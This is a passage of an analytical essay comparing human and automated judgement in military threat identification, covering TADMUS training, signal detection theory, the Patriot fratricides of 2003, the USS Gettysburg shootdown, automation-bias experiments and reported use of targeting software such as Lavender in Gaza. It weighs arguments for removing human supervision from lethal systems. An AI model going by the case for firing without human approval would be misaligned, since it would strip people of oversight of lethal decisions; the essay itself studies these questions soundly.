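| Pieces of conflicting evidence noticed at each pause | 0.9 and 1.4 | 1.6 and 2.6 |
| Agreement with an expert, in the scenario where training helped | 43% and 77% | 60% and 81% |
| Agreement with the expert in the other scenario | No change | No change |

In the first group's successful scenario, an approaching contact might have been taking part in a sea rescue or using the rescue as cover for an attack. Untrained officers were more inclined to call it hostile and to send fighters or aim fire-control radar at it, while trained officers were more inclined to offer help. The differences in action were only marginally significant. The expert was also the retired officer who had written the scenarios, and the simulation stopped for questions, which gave everyone time to think. This is decent evidence that officers can learn to question a hostile label, but weaker evidence that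 they would do so with only two minutes left to decide.

*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, a 1999 summary by Johnston, Paris and Smith, reports that both the displays and the training improved performance under stress. A test of the two together was then still in progress.

The course's designers also noticed that less experienced officers tended to look only at speed, altitude, distance and heading, while experienced officers asked whether the aircraft could have found the ship from so far away, why it had passed a better target, and at what range its owners had fired in the past. Training in the second group cut the share of arguments based on present and past movement from 61% to 51%. A program that judges hostility from movement alone therefore uses only the evidence that less experienced officers rely on too much.

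### Long watches and rare events

Little happens during most of a sailor's watch, and in those hours inattention is more of a worry than fear. In *Team performance on monitoring tasks*, Ilgen, Hollenbeck and colleagues (1995) had 20 four-person teams work two three-hour sessions on a simulation of naval command. Performance fell over the watch, as earlier vigilance research predicted, and also dropped after a critical signal. *Integrating the Human into the Total System* (2013) reports that lack of sleep impaired complex decisions and target identification in experienced soldiers and military cadets.

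People now often cite a study of security cameras to argue against human lookouts. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014) asked 84 infantry personnel with experience of watching such cameras, and 87 civilians without it, to report anything suspicious in a video. The video showed a staged quarrel, a drug deal and a bicycle theft. Meanwhile, a woman appeared in the background for nine seconds. In one version she put down a suspicious parcel, and in the other she was dressed as a pirate with a parrot on her shoulder.

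Afterwards, 66% of the participants failed to report her correctly. The soldiers did no better than the civilians, and those who had watched for 43 minutes did no worse than those who had watched for two. In the 2026 study of disguised boats, Reifschneider cites this result as evidence that human operators can miss salient events.

The overall miss rate includes the roughly half of participants who were shown the pirate, which security staff have little reason to look for. Among those shown the woman with the parcel, 55% missed the parcel. The miss rate falls to 24% if any mention of a figure in the background counts as noticing her, but that is still high for a possible bomb in a clear picture on a single screen. When Näsholm and colleagues told 20 other people what to look for, all of them saw it.

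The problem was apparently that the participants were busy with another suspicious event, not their eyes or the length of the watch. The crew of the Vincennes was similarly busy with gunboats. Software that checks every contact continuously does not have this weakness, which supports Dickinson's plan to automate the watching but not the further step of automating the judgement.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Näsholm and colleagues describe an experiment in which people searching simulated luggage missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one bag in a hundred did. Hostile boats are much rarer than that in most harbours. A bored lookout in peacetime may therefore need far more evidence before raising the alarm than a frightened one after an intelligence warning.

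### Poorer discrimination or a lower bar

Those two lookouts might be equally good at telling attackers from fishermen. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for problems such as reading radar screens, measures this ability separately from a person's readiness to say "hostile".

The theory treats each contact as producing some amount of evidence of hostility. Attackers produce more on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and a higher d′ means better discrimination. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the observer starts to say "hostile", and works like the threshold in software. If both groups follow normal curves with the same spread,

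d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where the hit rate is the share of attackers labelled hostile, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless contacts labelled hostile, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The criterion is minus the average of the two z values. Zero means no leaning either way, and a negative value means a readiness to say "hostile".

Suppose a calm officer has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56. Under stress, the same officer catches 95% of attackers but also labels 25% of harmless contacts hostile, so d′ falls to 2.32. These rates are invented, and the last two rows of the table are calculated from them.

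| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Stressed | 95% | 25% | 2.32 | −0.49 |
| Calm discrimination with a lower bar | 95% | 18% | 2.56 | −0.36 |
| Stressed discrimination with the bar put back | 88% | 12% | 2.32 | 0 |

The stressed officer is a little worse at telling attackers from non-attackers and also needs less evidence to judge someone a threat. If only this evidence threshold had changed, catching 95% of attackers would have meant an 18% false alarm rate. So about half of the increase in false alarms from 10% to 25% comes from the lower threshold, and the other half comes from the officer's poorer ability to tell the two groups apart.

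The two problems need different remedies. A commander can raise the threshold for a "hostile" judgment with a rule, such as requiring a second sign of attack. In the table, this halves the false alarms but also lets more attackers through. Poorer discrimination requires making attackers and fishermen easier to tell apart, for example through sleep, fewer simultaneous tasks, a better display or a patrol boat sent to look.

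Requiring less evidence before engaging can also be the right response. In one practice scenario from the TADMUS course, Iranian fighters approach the ship rapidly and most trainees hold fire. Later, an Iranian boat shoots at the ship, a similar group of fighters approaches, and most trainees decide to engage, although the rules, read literally, call for the same decision both times. The boat's attack makes another attack more likely, so trainees need less additional evidence to justify engaging. But fear may lead them to accept even less evidence than the new facts justify.

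Experiments with police suggest that fear can lower the threshold for judging someone a threat. Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012), in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, had 36 police officers respond to suspects who suddenly appeared and either fired a gun or surrendered unarmed. In the high-anxiety condition, a small cannon could shoot plastic bullets back at the officers. There, the officers were more inclined to shoot, fired faster and less accurately, and more often shot people who were surrendering. Training may help correct a poorly set threshold. Correll and colleagues (2007), in *Across the Thin Blue Line*, used a shooting simulation to compare police officers with members of the public. The civilians needed less evidence to shoot a Black man than a white man, while the officers used about the same threshold for both.

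These experiments support the premise about stress better than TADMUS does, because Nieuwenhuys and colleagues compared the same people with and without a threat. But their officers had only a moment to react to a person a few metres away. A ship's crew usually has minutes, works as a team and sees symbols on a screen, so the size of the effect may be quite different.

### Arkin's argument and the replies

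Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known case that machines could do better than people. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argues that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure who is in front of it. It would feel no anger or panic, could combine information from many sensors quickly, and might avoid scenario fulfillment, which Arkin illustrates with the Vincennes. Arkin claims only that such machines might eventually behave better than human soldiers, not that they would be perfect.

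In signal detection terms, the point about self-protection concerns the threshold for judging a contact hostile. It works well for an unmanned patrol boat, which can approach a suspicious vessel and risk being blown up. It works much less well for a cruiser's air-defence system, because waiting puts several hundred sailors at risk even if a computer makes the decision. People also still have to choose the threshold, and a navy that remembers the attack on the USS Stark can set it low out of fear. A person who controls an unmanned boat from shore has no reason to fear for their own life either, so moving the crew out of danger provides much of the same benefit while keeping human judgement.

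Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, replied mainly that machines lack the senses and the understanding of a situation needed to tell combatants from civilians. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), he also argues that the law doesn't define a civilian precisely enough to program. His point about the senses is dated because image recognition is far better now, and current AI systems can reason about context in ways that nobody could program in 2012. But better reasoning can't supply evidence that the sensors never collected. If a disguised boat's track looks just like a fishing boat's, even a calm and very intelligent machine has to guess.

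In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argues that a decision to kill requires a human being to consider the particular case, much as a court must consider a defendant's. His objection doesn't depend on how accurate the machines are. It applies to lethal force and has little bearing on software that only flags a boat for a sailor to check. Arkin's supporters can also reply that human consideration did not save the passengers of Flight 655. If a machine did kill far fewer innocent people, requiring a human decision would lead to more innocent deaths, and Asaro's principle would have to be important enough to justify them.

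### The missing comparison

Evidence about human error alone can't show whether a machine would kill fewer people. That requires a comparison that Biswas and Nene left out, in which people and software judge the same contacts from the same information and someone else knows which are hostile. The test should include mostly harmless traffic, record false alarms and misses separately, and put the people under pressure in only some runs. It should also include people working with the software, because the dispute is about whether to remove human supervision.

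No public study discussed so far meets these conditions. Hutchins and colleagues tested officers but no program, and Reifschneider's evaluation tested software but no lookouts. Liebhaber and Feher came closer when they compared their program's threat ratings with those of 17 experienced people. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but the reported significance level implies that it rests on only about ten data points. A correlation also doesn't reflect where the program sets its threshold for a threat, since a program that rated every aircraft two points too high would get the same figure. And because the officers' ratings were the standard, the comparison couldn't have shown that the program was better than the officers.

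The closest study to a direct test is probably *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023). In this simulation, participants manoeuvred a ship to find out which of six others was hostile, and an accurate but imperfect algorithm highlighted the ship it rated most likely. With this help people became faster and more accurate, but they still performed below the level they could have reached. This suggests that leaving the final choice to a person may reduce performance, at least where the algorithm is good and the hostile behaviours are known in advance. The study doesn't show what would happen with naval officers, real traffic and an attacker who has studied the algorithm.

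The full comparison would not be especially hard to run. In a simulator like the one used in TADMUS, researchers already know which contacts are hostile, so they could give the same scenarios to a program and to rested, tired and overloaded crews. The contacts would still be simulated, but the program's results would be comparable with the crews'.

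## Human supervision of automatic air defence

A crew could beat a program in such a comparison and still be too slow to stop a missile. Some anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the earth hides them until they are close. A radar 20 metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 90 seconds. A supersonic missile at 800 metres per second covers it in 35. The crew must notice the missile, identify it and decide to fire early enough for its own missile to intercept it, and must do this ten times if ten missiles arrive together.

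The best argument for letting a machine fire without waiting for a person is that a mass attack by ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot, or who kept interrupting the machine. Even people who distrust automation accept this. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) looks back on more than 35 years of work on air defence, much of it as a psychologist for the US Army. He is mostly pessimistic about automatic weapons, but he agrees with this argument.

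### Firing under preset rules

Phalanx, the gun that was on standby aboard USS Stark, has its own radar. In automatic mode it searches for anything moving fast enough, and directly enough towards the ship, to be a missile. It opens fire at one or two kilometres, a few seconds before impact. Aegis works at longer range and with more elaborate rules. The crew can set conditions in advance, such as a certain speed, height and direction and no friendly IFF reply, and choose what the system does when a contact meets them. It can only label the contact, recommend firing or, in its most automatic setting, launch a missile unless somebody stops it.

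Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires at aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot (human approval). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement (human supervision). An engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very little else flies there, and a country under nuclear attack would tolerate many mistakes. Patriot operates in the lower sky, which is full of aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using that mode in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time to authorise each shot.

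People still make decisions in all three systems, but make many of them before the contact appears. Whether that is good enough depends on how well a rule written in advance can identify an attacker.

A machine can judge the hostility of a ballistic missile quite well. The missile climbs and falls in a steep arc, much faster than any airliner, and a computer can calculate roughly where it will land. No civilian aircraft flies this way, and the missile has no pilot who might turn back, so once the machine has identified it, there is hardly any intent left to judge. A motorboat heading for a tanker is much harder to judge, because its track may fit both an attack and a pleasure trip, and the person steering can change course at any moment.

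Other missiles are less distinctive. A cruise missile is in effect a small aircraft without a pilot. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals to destroy it, flies at speeds and heights that a fighter jet can also reach. The three aircraft shootdowns described next each happened because a screen showed a missile.

### Two friendly aircraft over Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, although they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged that Patriot had done its main job very well. Nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot was defending. The batteries fired at all nine, destroyed eight and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths.

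Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the three people in them. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the system misclassified the first, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed against such missiles. Patriot had no role against aircraft, but the misclassification made the Tornado a permitted target.

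Commanders then wanted a second look before any further shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered the launchers put on standby, so that the system could select a target without firing at it. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only meant to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher that became ready fired. The missile's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be there. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what it had hit.

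The safeguard failed because the step commanders had added to give somebody time to think became the trigger for firing.

American Patriot units fired at only 11 targets in the whole campaign, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. The other nine were all ballistic missiles. The system was therefore right in nine of the ten engagements where it labelled the target a ballistic missile, which is the easier recognition problem. Anti-radiation missiles are harder to recognise, and the one time an American battery fired at a supposed one, it killed the crew of the Tornado.

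Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and Patriot shot down two of them, or roughly one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board points out that with some 60 batteries in operation, there must have been millions of occasions on which a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen eventually. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, which is why such a rare error still accounted for nearly a fifth of all firings.

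An operator who doubted a label had little to check it against except the system that had produced it, because two things that might have exposed the errors did not work properly. The first was Mode IV, the coded military form of IFF, which the board found had "performed very poorly". It had also done badly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. The second was the connection between the batteries and the rest of the air defences. Links to other radars were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone", and some batteries had a poor connection even to their own headquarters.

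People also misidentified targets in that war without input from Patriot. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one.

### A crew in name only

In both shootdowns, people at the controls could have stopped the engagement. Patriot operators can even abort a missile in flight, and the Army's board of inquiry thought there had been enough evidence to abort the one fired at the F/A-18. Hawley calls the board's judgement hindsight and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

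Tests over the years had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but according to Hawley's 2007 report, the developers did not fully correct the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. Crews instead learned a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." They practised routines until they knew them by heart, and commanders assessed them on those routines. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own investigators concluded that Patriot was too lethal a system for crews with so little training.

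Hawley concludes from this that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto" a fully automated one. The person in the control van has the formal power to veto the system's decisions, but lacks the knowledge to tell when to use it. American rules had long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but nobody had defined the phrase clearly. In Hawley's experience, developers and users thought that little more than "a warm body" at the controls met the requirement.

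Hawley had already warned the Army about this in an unpublished paper in 1992, after seeing how much confidence it had gained from the Gulf War. His own account is the only evidence of how closely the paper matched what happened eleven years later. But the Defense Science Board reached much the same view of the crews, and it too recommended giving operators more control and drills that included surprises.

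However, training may not be enough. The general who asked the Army's psychologists to study the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Watching a machine that is nearly always right gives people little practice at noticing its mistakes, and no exercise can include every strange situation in which it might fail. By 2017 Hawley was no longer sure what adequate training for the job would mean.

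### USS Gettysburg

The next case involved human approval, which ought to be safer than supervision because no weapon should be fired until a person has looked at the evidence and consented. Late on 21 December 2024 (Greenwich time), Houthi forces in Yemen were firing drones and cruise missiles at an American carrier group in the Red Sea. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence. Its captain decided to fire, and within about a minute the ship had launched missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. One missile hit its target just after the two crew members had ejected. Both survived, one with minor injuries (Associated Press, 2024). The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet.

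The Navy published its investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several faults. The first jet appeared on the Gettysburg as a Houthi cruise missile. The ship's IFF equipment, which should have identified the jet as friendly, had been failing on and off for weeks, and the sailors on duty did not know it was failing then. The radar plane overhead had radar trouble. The cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing. Air Force Times (2025) adds that the data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and that people on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had landed.

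Any of these sources might have contradicted the label. Their failure was also misleading, because a friendly jet whose IFF reply never reaches the screen looks exactly like a missile that doesn't send one. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that the systems were working. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), they blamed the captain most and called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available on the ship. They also faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology.

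Human checks outside the ship did not help in time either. The carrier group's lawyer noticed that the supposed missile now had the blue symbol of a friendly track, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the officer on watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that nobody challenged the captain firmly enough. The Gettysburg had sailed with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

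The crew of the Vincennes believed something that their correct data contradicted, while the crew of the Gettysburg believed data that were incomplete. Telling crews to trust the system to prevent the first kind of accident makes the second kind more likely. Crews need to know when to trust it. On the Gettysburg, that would have required an obvious warning that IFF had failed, which a computer could have given. Navy officials later said that the IFF problem affected other ships as well, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis.

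Some shootdowns of this kind involve little automation. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests the Patriot system, but according to later reports summarised by Air Data News, the pilot of a single Kuwaiti fighter may have been responsible. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that another American aircraft brought down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. That case is still under investigation. Both incidents are reminders that an argument against relying on machines does not by itself justify relying on people.

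### What people do when a machine disagrees

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Psychologists have tried to measure its strength in experiments, because shootdowns are too rare and too messy to show it.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played the part of a drone operator. They saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot, which had introduced itself as a fallible partner, agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to launch a missile.

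Before hearing from the robot, participants were right 72.1% of the time. When it disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%, barely better than chance. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds.

They still relied partly on what they remembered, though. If participants were as accurate before a disagreement as they were overall, these figures imply that they gave up correct answers about 53% of the time and wrong ones about 72% of the time. Giving way was also fairly reasonable, since they were unsure of what they had seen and never found out whether they or the robot had been right. People who thought the robot intelligent gave way more often. The participants were not soldiers and the task was a memory test, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a warship. But the participants' situation resembled that of Patriot crews in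 2003 in one important way, because both groups had to judge a machine whose mistakes they had seldom or never seen.

Patriot's operators were arguably in a worse position than the people Holbrook and colleagues studied, who formed their own view before the robot gave its assessment. An operator usually sees the system's label first.

How much people know about AI seems to affect how far they trust it, but trust doesn't simply fall as knowledge grows. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the task of identifying aircraft, with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. A crew that has just completed a short introductory course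 may therefore be the most likely to rely too much on an algorithm.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. This is encouraging, but the academy selects its students, fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did answered a survey in about twelve minutes, without the danger of combat. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove military training caused the difference.

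The same study warns of the opposite fault, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, where people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. The study uses the Vincennes as an example, but it is a poor one because Aegis had not correctly identified the airliner, so the crew had no such identification to reject.

People tend to sound sceptical of machine advice when they describe their own attitudes to it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions with ethical dilemmas, none of the participants advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. Resolving a moral dilemma is different from identifying an object in a blurred picture, but a commander still shouldn't take a crew's assurance that it stays sceptical as evidence that it does.

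The broadest evidence comes from outside the armed forces. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, a person working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks. Working together improved on the person's results when the person was better than the AI, but worsened the AI's results when the AI was better.

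That last result supports Biswas and Nene more directly than anything in their own papers. If software becomes better than crews at classifying contacts, the average experimental result suggests that a crew's interventions will lower its accuracy. But that average comes from ordinary cases, and armed forces keep supervisors largely for extraordinary ones, such as interference that appears as a missile track. A supervisor who slightly lowers accuracy on most days could still justify the job by preventing one disaster.

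*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* gives a more hopeful interpretation of the same experiments. Most of them never told participants whether their answers were right, so participants could not learn when to trust the AI. Results were somewhat better in the experiments that gave this feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when participants also got feedback and worse results when they did not, perhaps because a plausible explanation is persuasive whether or not it is true. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between them could explain the results.

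An earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more errors of automation bias with a machine that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving the software may therefore make people worse at supervising it.

### When a supervisor helps

Suppose that a machine will fire at every contact it labels hostile unless a supervisor overrules it. In some period it produces *N*<sub>f</sub> false alarms and *N*<sub>t</sub> true ones. The supervisor overturns a share *a* of the false alarms and a share *b* of the true ones. As before, *F* is the loss from a false engagement and *M* the loss from a miss. *D* is the loss from delay, because some attackers get through while the supervisor is thinking. The supervisor does more good than harm when

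*a* × *N*<sub>f</sub> × *F* > *b* × *N*<sub>t</sub> × *M* + *D*.

If the delay costs nothing, this becomes

*a* / *b* > (*N*<sub>t</sub> / *N*<sub>f</sub>) × (*M* / *F*).

The left side measures the supervisor's skill as how many times more likely they are to overturn a false alarm than a true one. The right side is the odds that a hostile label is correct, multiplied by how many times worse a miss is than a false engagement. A supervisor therefore needs more skill when the machine's hostile labels are usually right, or when missing an attacker is much worse than a false engagement.

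In 2003, Patriot had nine true alarms and two false ones, and the false alarms killed an average of 1.5 people per aircraft. Suppose a ballistic missile that got through would have killed ten people. True alarms were then 4.5 times as common as false ones, and overturning a true alarm would have killed about 6.7 times as many people as accepting a false one. To be useful, a supervisor would therefore have to be at least 4.5 × 6.7, or about 30, times as likely to overturn a false alarm as a true one.

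The participants in the robot experiment fall far short of that. They would have disagreed with a wrong label about 72% of the time and stood by that disagreement about 47% of the time, so they would have overturned roughly 34% of wrong labels. By the same reasoning, they would have overturned about 9% of correct labels, so they would have been only about four times as likely to overturn a wrong label as a correct one. The table compares a supervisor like them with a hypothetical expert, assuming that the delay from checking lets one in every hundred missiles through.

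| | Weak supervisor | Expert supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms overturned | 34% | 90% |
| True alarms overturned | 9% | 1% |
| Deaths prevented among aircrew | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Deaths from missiles the supervisor let through | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Deaths from delay | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Overall effect | About 8 more deaths | About 1 fewer death |

The weak supervisor causes far more deaths than he or she prevents, and even the expert prevents only slightly more than he or she causes. If the check took longer and let five missiles in a hundred through, the expert would also do more harm than good. But these results depend heavily on the assumption that each missile that gets through kills ten people. If each killed one person on average, even the weak supervisor would prevent slightly more deaths than he or she caused. In 2003 commanders feared chemical warheads, so a higher number would have seemed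 right to them.

The Air Force responded to the second shootdown with an extreme form of supervision. It took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific approval for each shot. Ballistic missiles usually arrive too fast for that, so in practice the rule would have stopped the units from firing on most true alarms as well as the false ones. By Hawley's account, the rule took Patriot out of the fight, and it was lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles.

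For boats, the same inequality leads to the opposite conclusion. In the earlier port example, where one boat in 10,000 is an attacker, there were about 1,300 false flags for each true one, and a miss was ten times as bad as a false engagement. The right side is then 10 divided by 1,300, or less than 0.01. A supervisor who overturned flags by tossing a coin would have an *a*/*b* of exactly 1 and easily satisfy the inequality. A machine whose hostile labels are nearly always wrong should not fire at all, so almost anything that stops it is an improvement.

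Applying lessons from one setting to the other is therefore risky. Defenders of automation can point to missile defence, where labels are mostly right, operators have only seconds to decide, and an average person's veto may do harm, but none of those conditions holds for a fishing boat twenty minutes away.

The inequality also leaves out two benefits of supervision. A supervisor may spot an attacker that the machine has labelled harmless, or may notice that the machine has broken down and switch it off before it labels anything.

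### Two remedies for weak supervision

Biswas and Nene would take the Patriot crews as proof that human supervision is worthless and should be removed, whereas Hawley and the Defense Science Board concluded from the same crews that supervisors need more knowledge and control. Both sides agree that people supervise badly, so evidence of this cannot settle their disagreement.

The better argument for removing human supervision is that armed forces have had decades to produce good supervisors and have mostly failed. After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added checks on decisions to fire, and taught crews how to question a label. Yet in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was hardly any longer, that operators still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests. If a government won't pay for expert supervisors,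 it must choose between weak ones and none, and the table suggests that having none could be better for ballistic missiles.

However, the errors in 2003 came from software that mislabelled the Tornado and interference that made the system detect a nonexistent missile, not from the supervisors. With nobody in the control vans, Patriot in automatic mode would have fired at both. Removing a weak supervisor eliminates the wrong vetoes and the delay, but it does not reduce the false alarms, and it rules out having a good supervisor to catch them.

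An armed force can also mix the remedies, for example by letting the machine fire by itself at contacts on a steep ballistic arc, where labels are reliable and time is shortest, and requiring approval for anything that flies as an aircraft could. Hawley's main technical complaint about Patriot was that its automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence it. Dividing contacts by type would have protected the Tornado only if contacts labelled as anti-radiation missiles had needed approval. It would not have protected the F/A-18, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile.

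Human supervisors can be strengthened with more time, better training and better evidence. Time is the hardest to provide because it depends on detecting the attacker further away, though a commander can save some by not seeking approval from distant headquarters. Training should include cases in which the machine is wrong, with the correct answer revealed afterwards, because operators in real service may go years without seeing a mistake. Simulators can present such cases far more often than war does, and may keep operators wary of a very accurate machine, but trainers can only simulate failures they have thought of.

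Independent evidence probably matters most. A person who sees only the machine's label and the data behind it can do little except agree or guess. Patriot's operators needed a working IFF system and a view from other radars, and the crew of the Gettysburg needed to know that their IFF system had failed. The Defense Science Board also suggested safe return corridors, agreed routes for returning friendly aircraft. A jet inside the corridor is probably friendly even if its transponder is broken, and both the software and the operator can use that information. Pilots have to keep to the route, and planners have to change it before the enemy learns to send missiles along it.

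## Human review of targets proposed by AI in Gaza and Iran

Patriot crews had only seconds to decide because missiles were already on their way. Forces that use software to choose targets for their own attacks usually have longer, and a person formally approves each strike. But in Gaza from October 2023 and in Iran from February 2026, software reportedly helped propose targets so fast that critics doubt that the approval was a meaningful check.

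### Targets on a list

AI targeting programs combine surveillance data, such as drone video, satellite images, intercepted messages and phone locations, and point out people, vehicles or buildings that an analyst may want to examine. Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel") suggests buildings and other objects, while its Lavender system suggests people. The American counterpart, the Maven Smart System, is made by the software company Palantir and shows many kinds of data on one screen.

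An analyst with a list of targets mostly judges status, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group or a building is a barracks, while a frigate's crew judges whether an approaching boat is about to attack. In principle, a machine is better suited to judging status than conduct. But it may mistake a militant's cousin for a militant if their phone records look similar.

A person on a target list also gets no radio call or warning shot, so he has no chance to show that he is harmless. But the attacker can usually wait. Waiting is riskier when the target is a militant, who may kill soldiers next month, than when it is a building, which will probably still be there tomorrow. There is less excuse for striking on weak evidence when a delay would do little harm.

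### The allegations about Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (+972 Magazine, 2024), the main account of the Lavender program, is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program analysed data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes the probable method, based on a 2023 presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer. The program receives data on known militants and on a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. It finds traits that the known militants share, then looks for them in the larger group. A book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit suggests some traits, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones. Many civilians also change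 phones during a war. Such a program can rank people by their resemblance to militants, but turning the ranking into a probability requires an estimate of how many of the people of unknown status are militants.

According to +972 Magazine's sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections about two weeks into the war and found 90% correct. The army then let officers act on Lavender's labels without looking at the evidence behind them. At its peak the program marked some 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior militants. One officer, "B.", claimed to have added nothing except "a stamp of approval". B. recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that it was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

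The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies this. In an account updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. Under IDF rules, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. Nobody may treat a person's presence in the database as sufficient proof.

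The two accounts disagree partly because one describes the rules and the other describes practice. An army can require independent examination while its officers skip it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The IDF told The Guardian that it does not use any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This broad denial is hard to accept because, in the 2023 presentation, the head of AI at the IDF's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool for finding new terrorists. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

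The claim about 20 seconds is less certain because it rests on testimony alone. The sources differ about how long the practice lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, about when others said the automatic approval began. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, points out that nobody can fully check such reports without access to the systems.

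### What a 90% success rate leaves out

The 90% is the share of Lavender's labels that were correct, so it already accounts for the base rate, unlike most of the accuracy figures for boats. If it held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were labelled wrongly. The Lieber Institute at West Point warns that the reported error rate could mean thousands of misidentified civilians.

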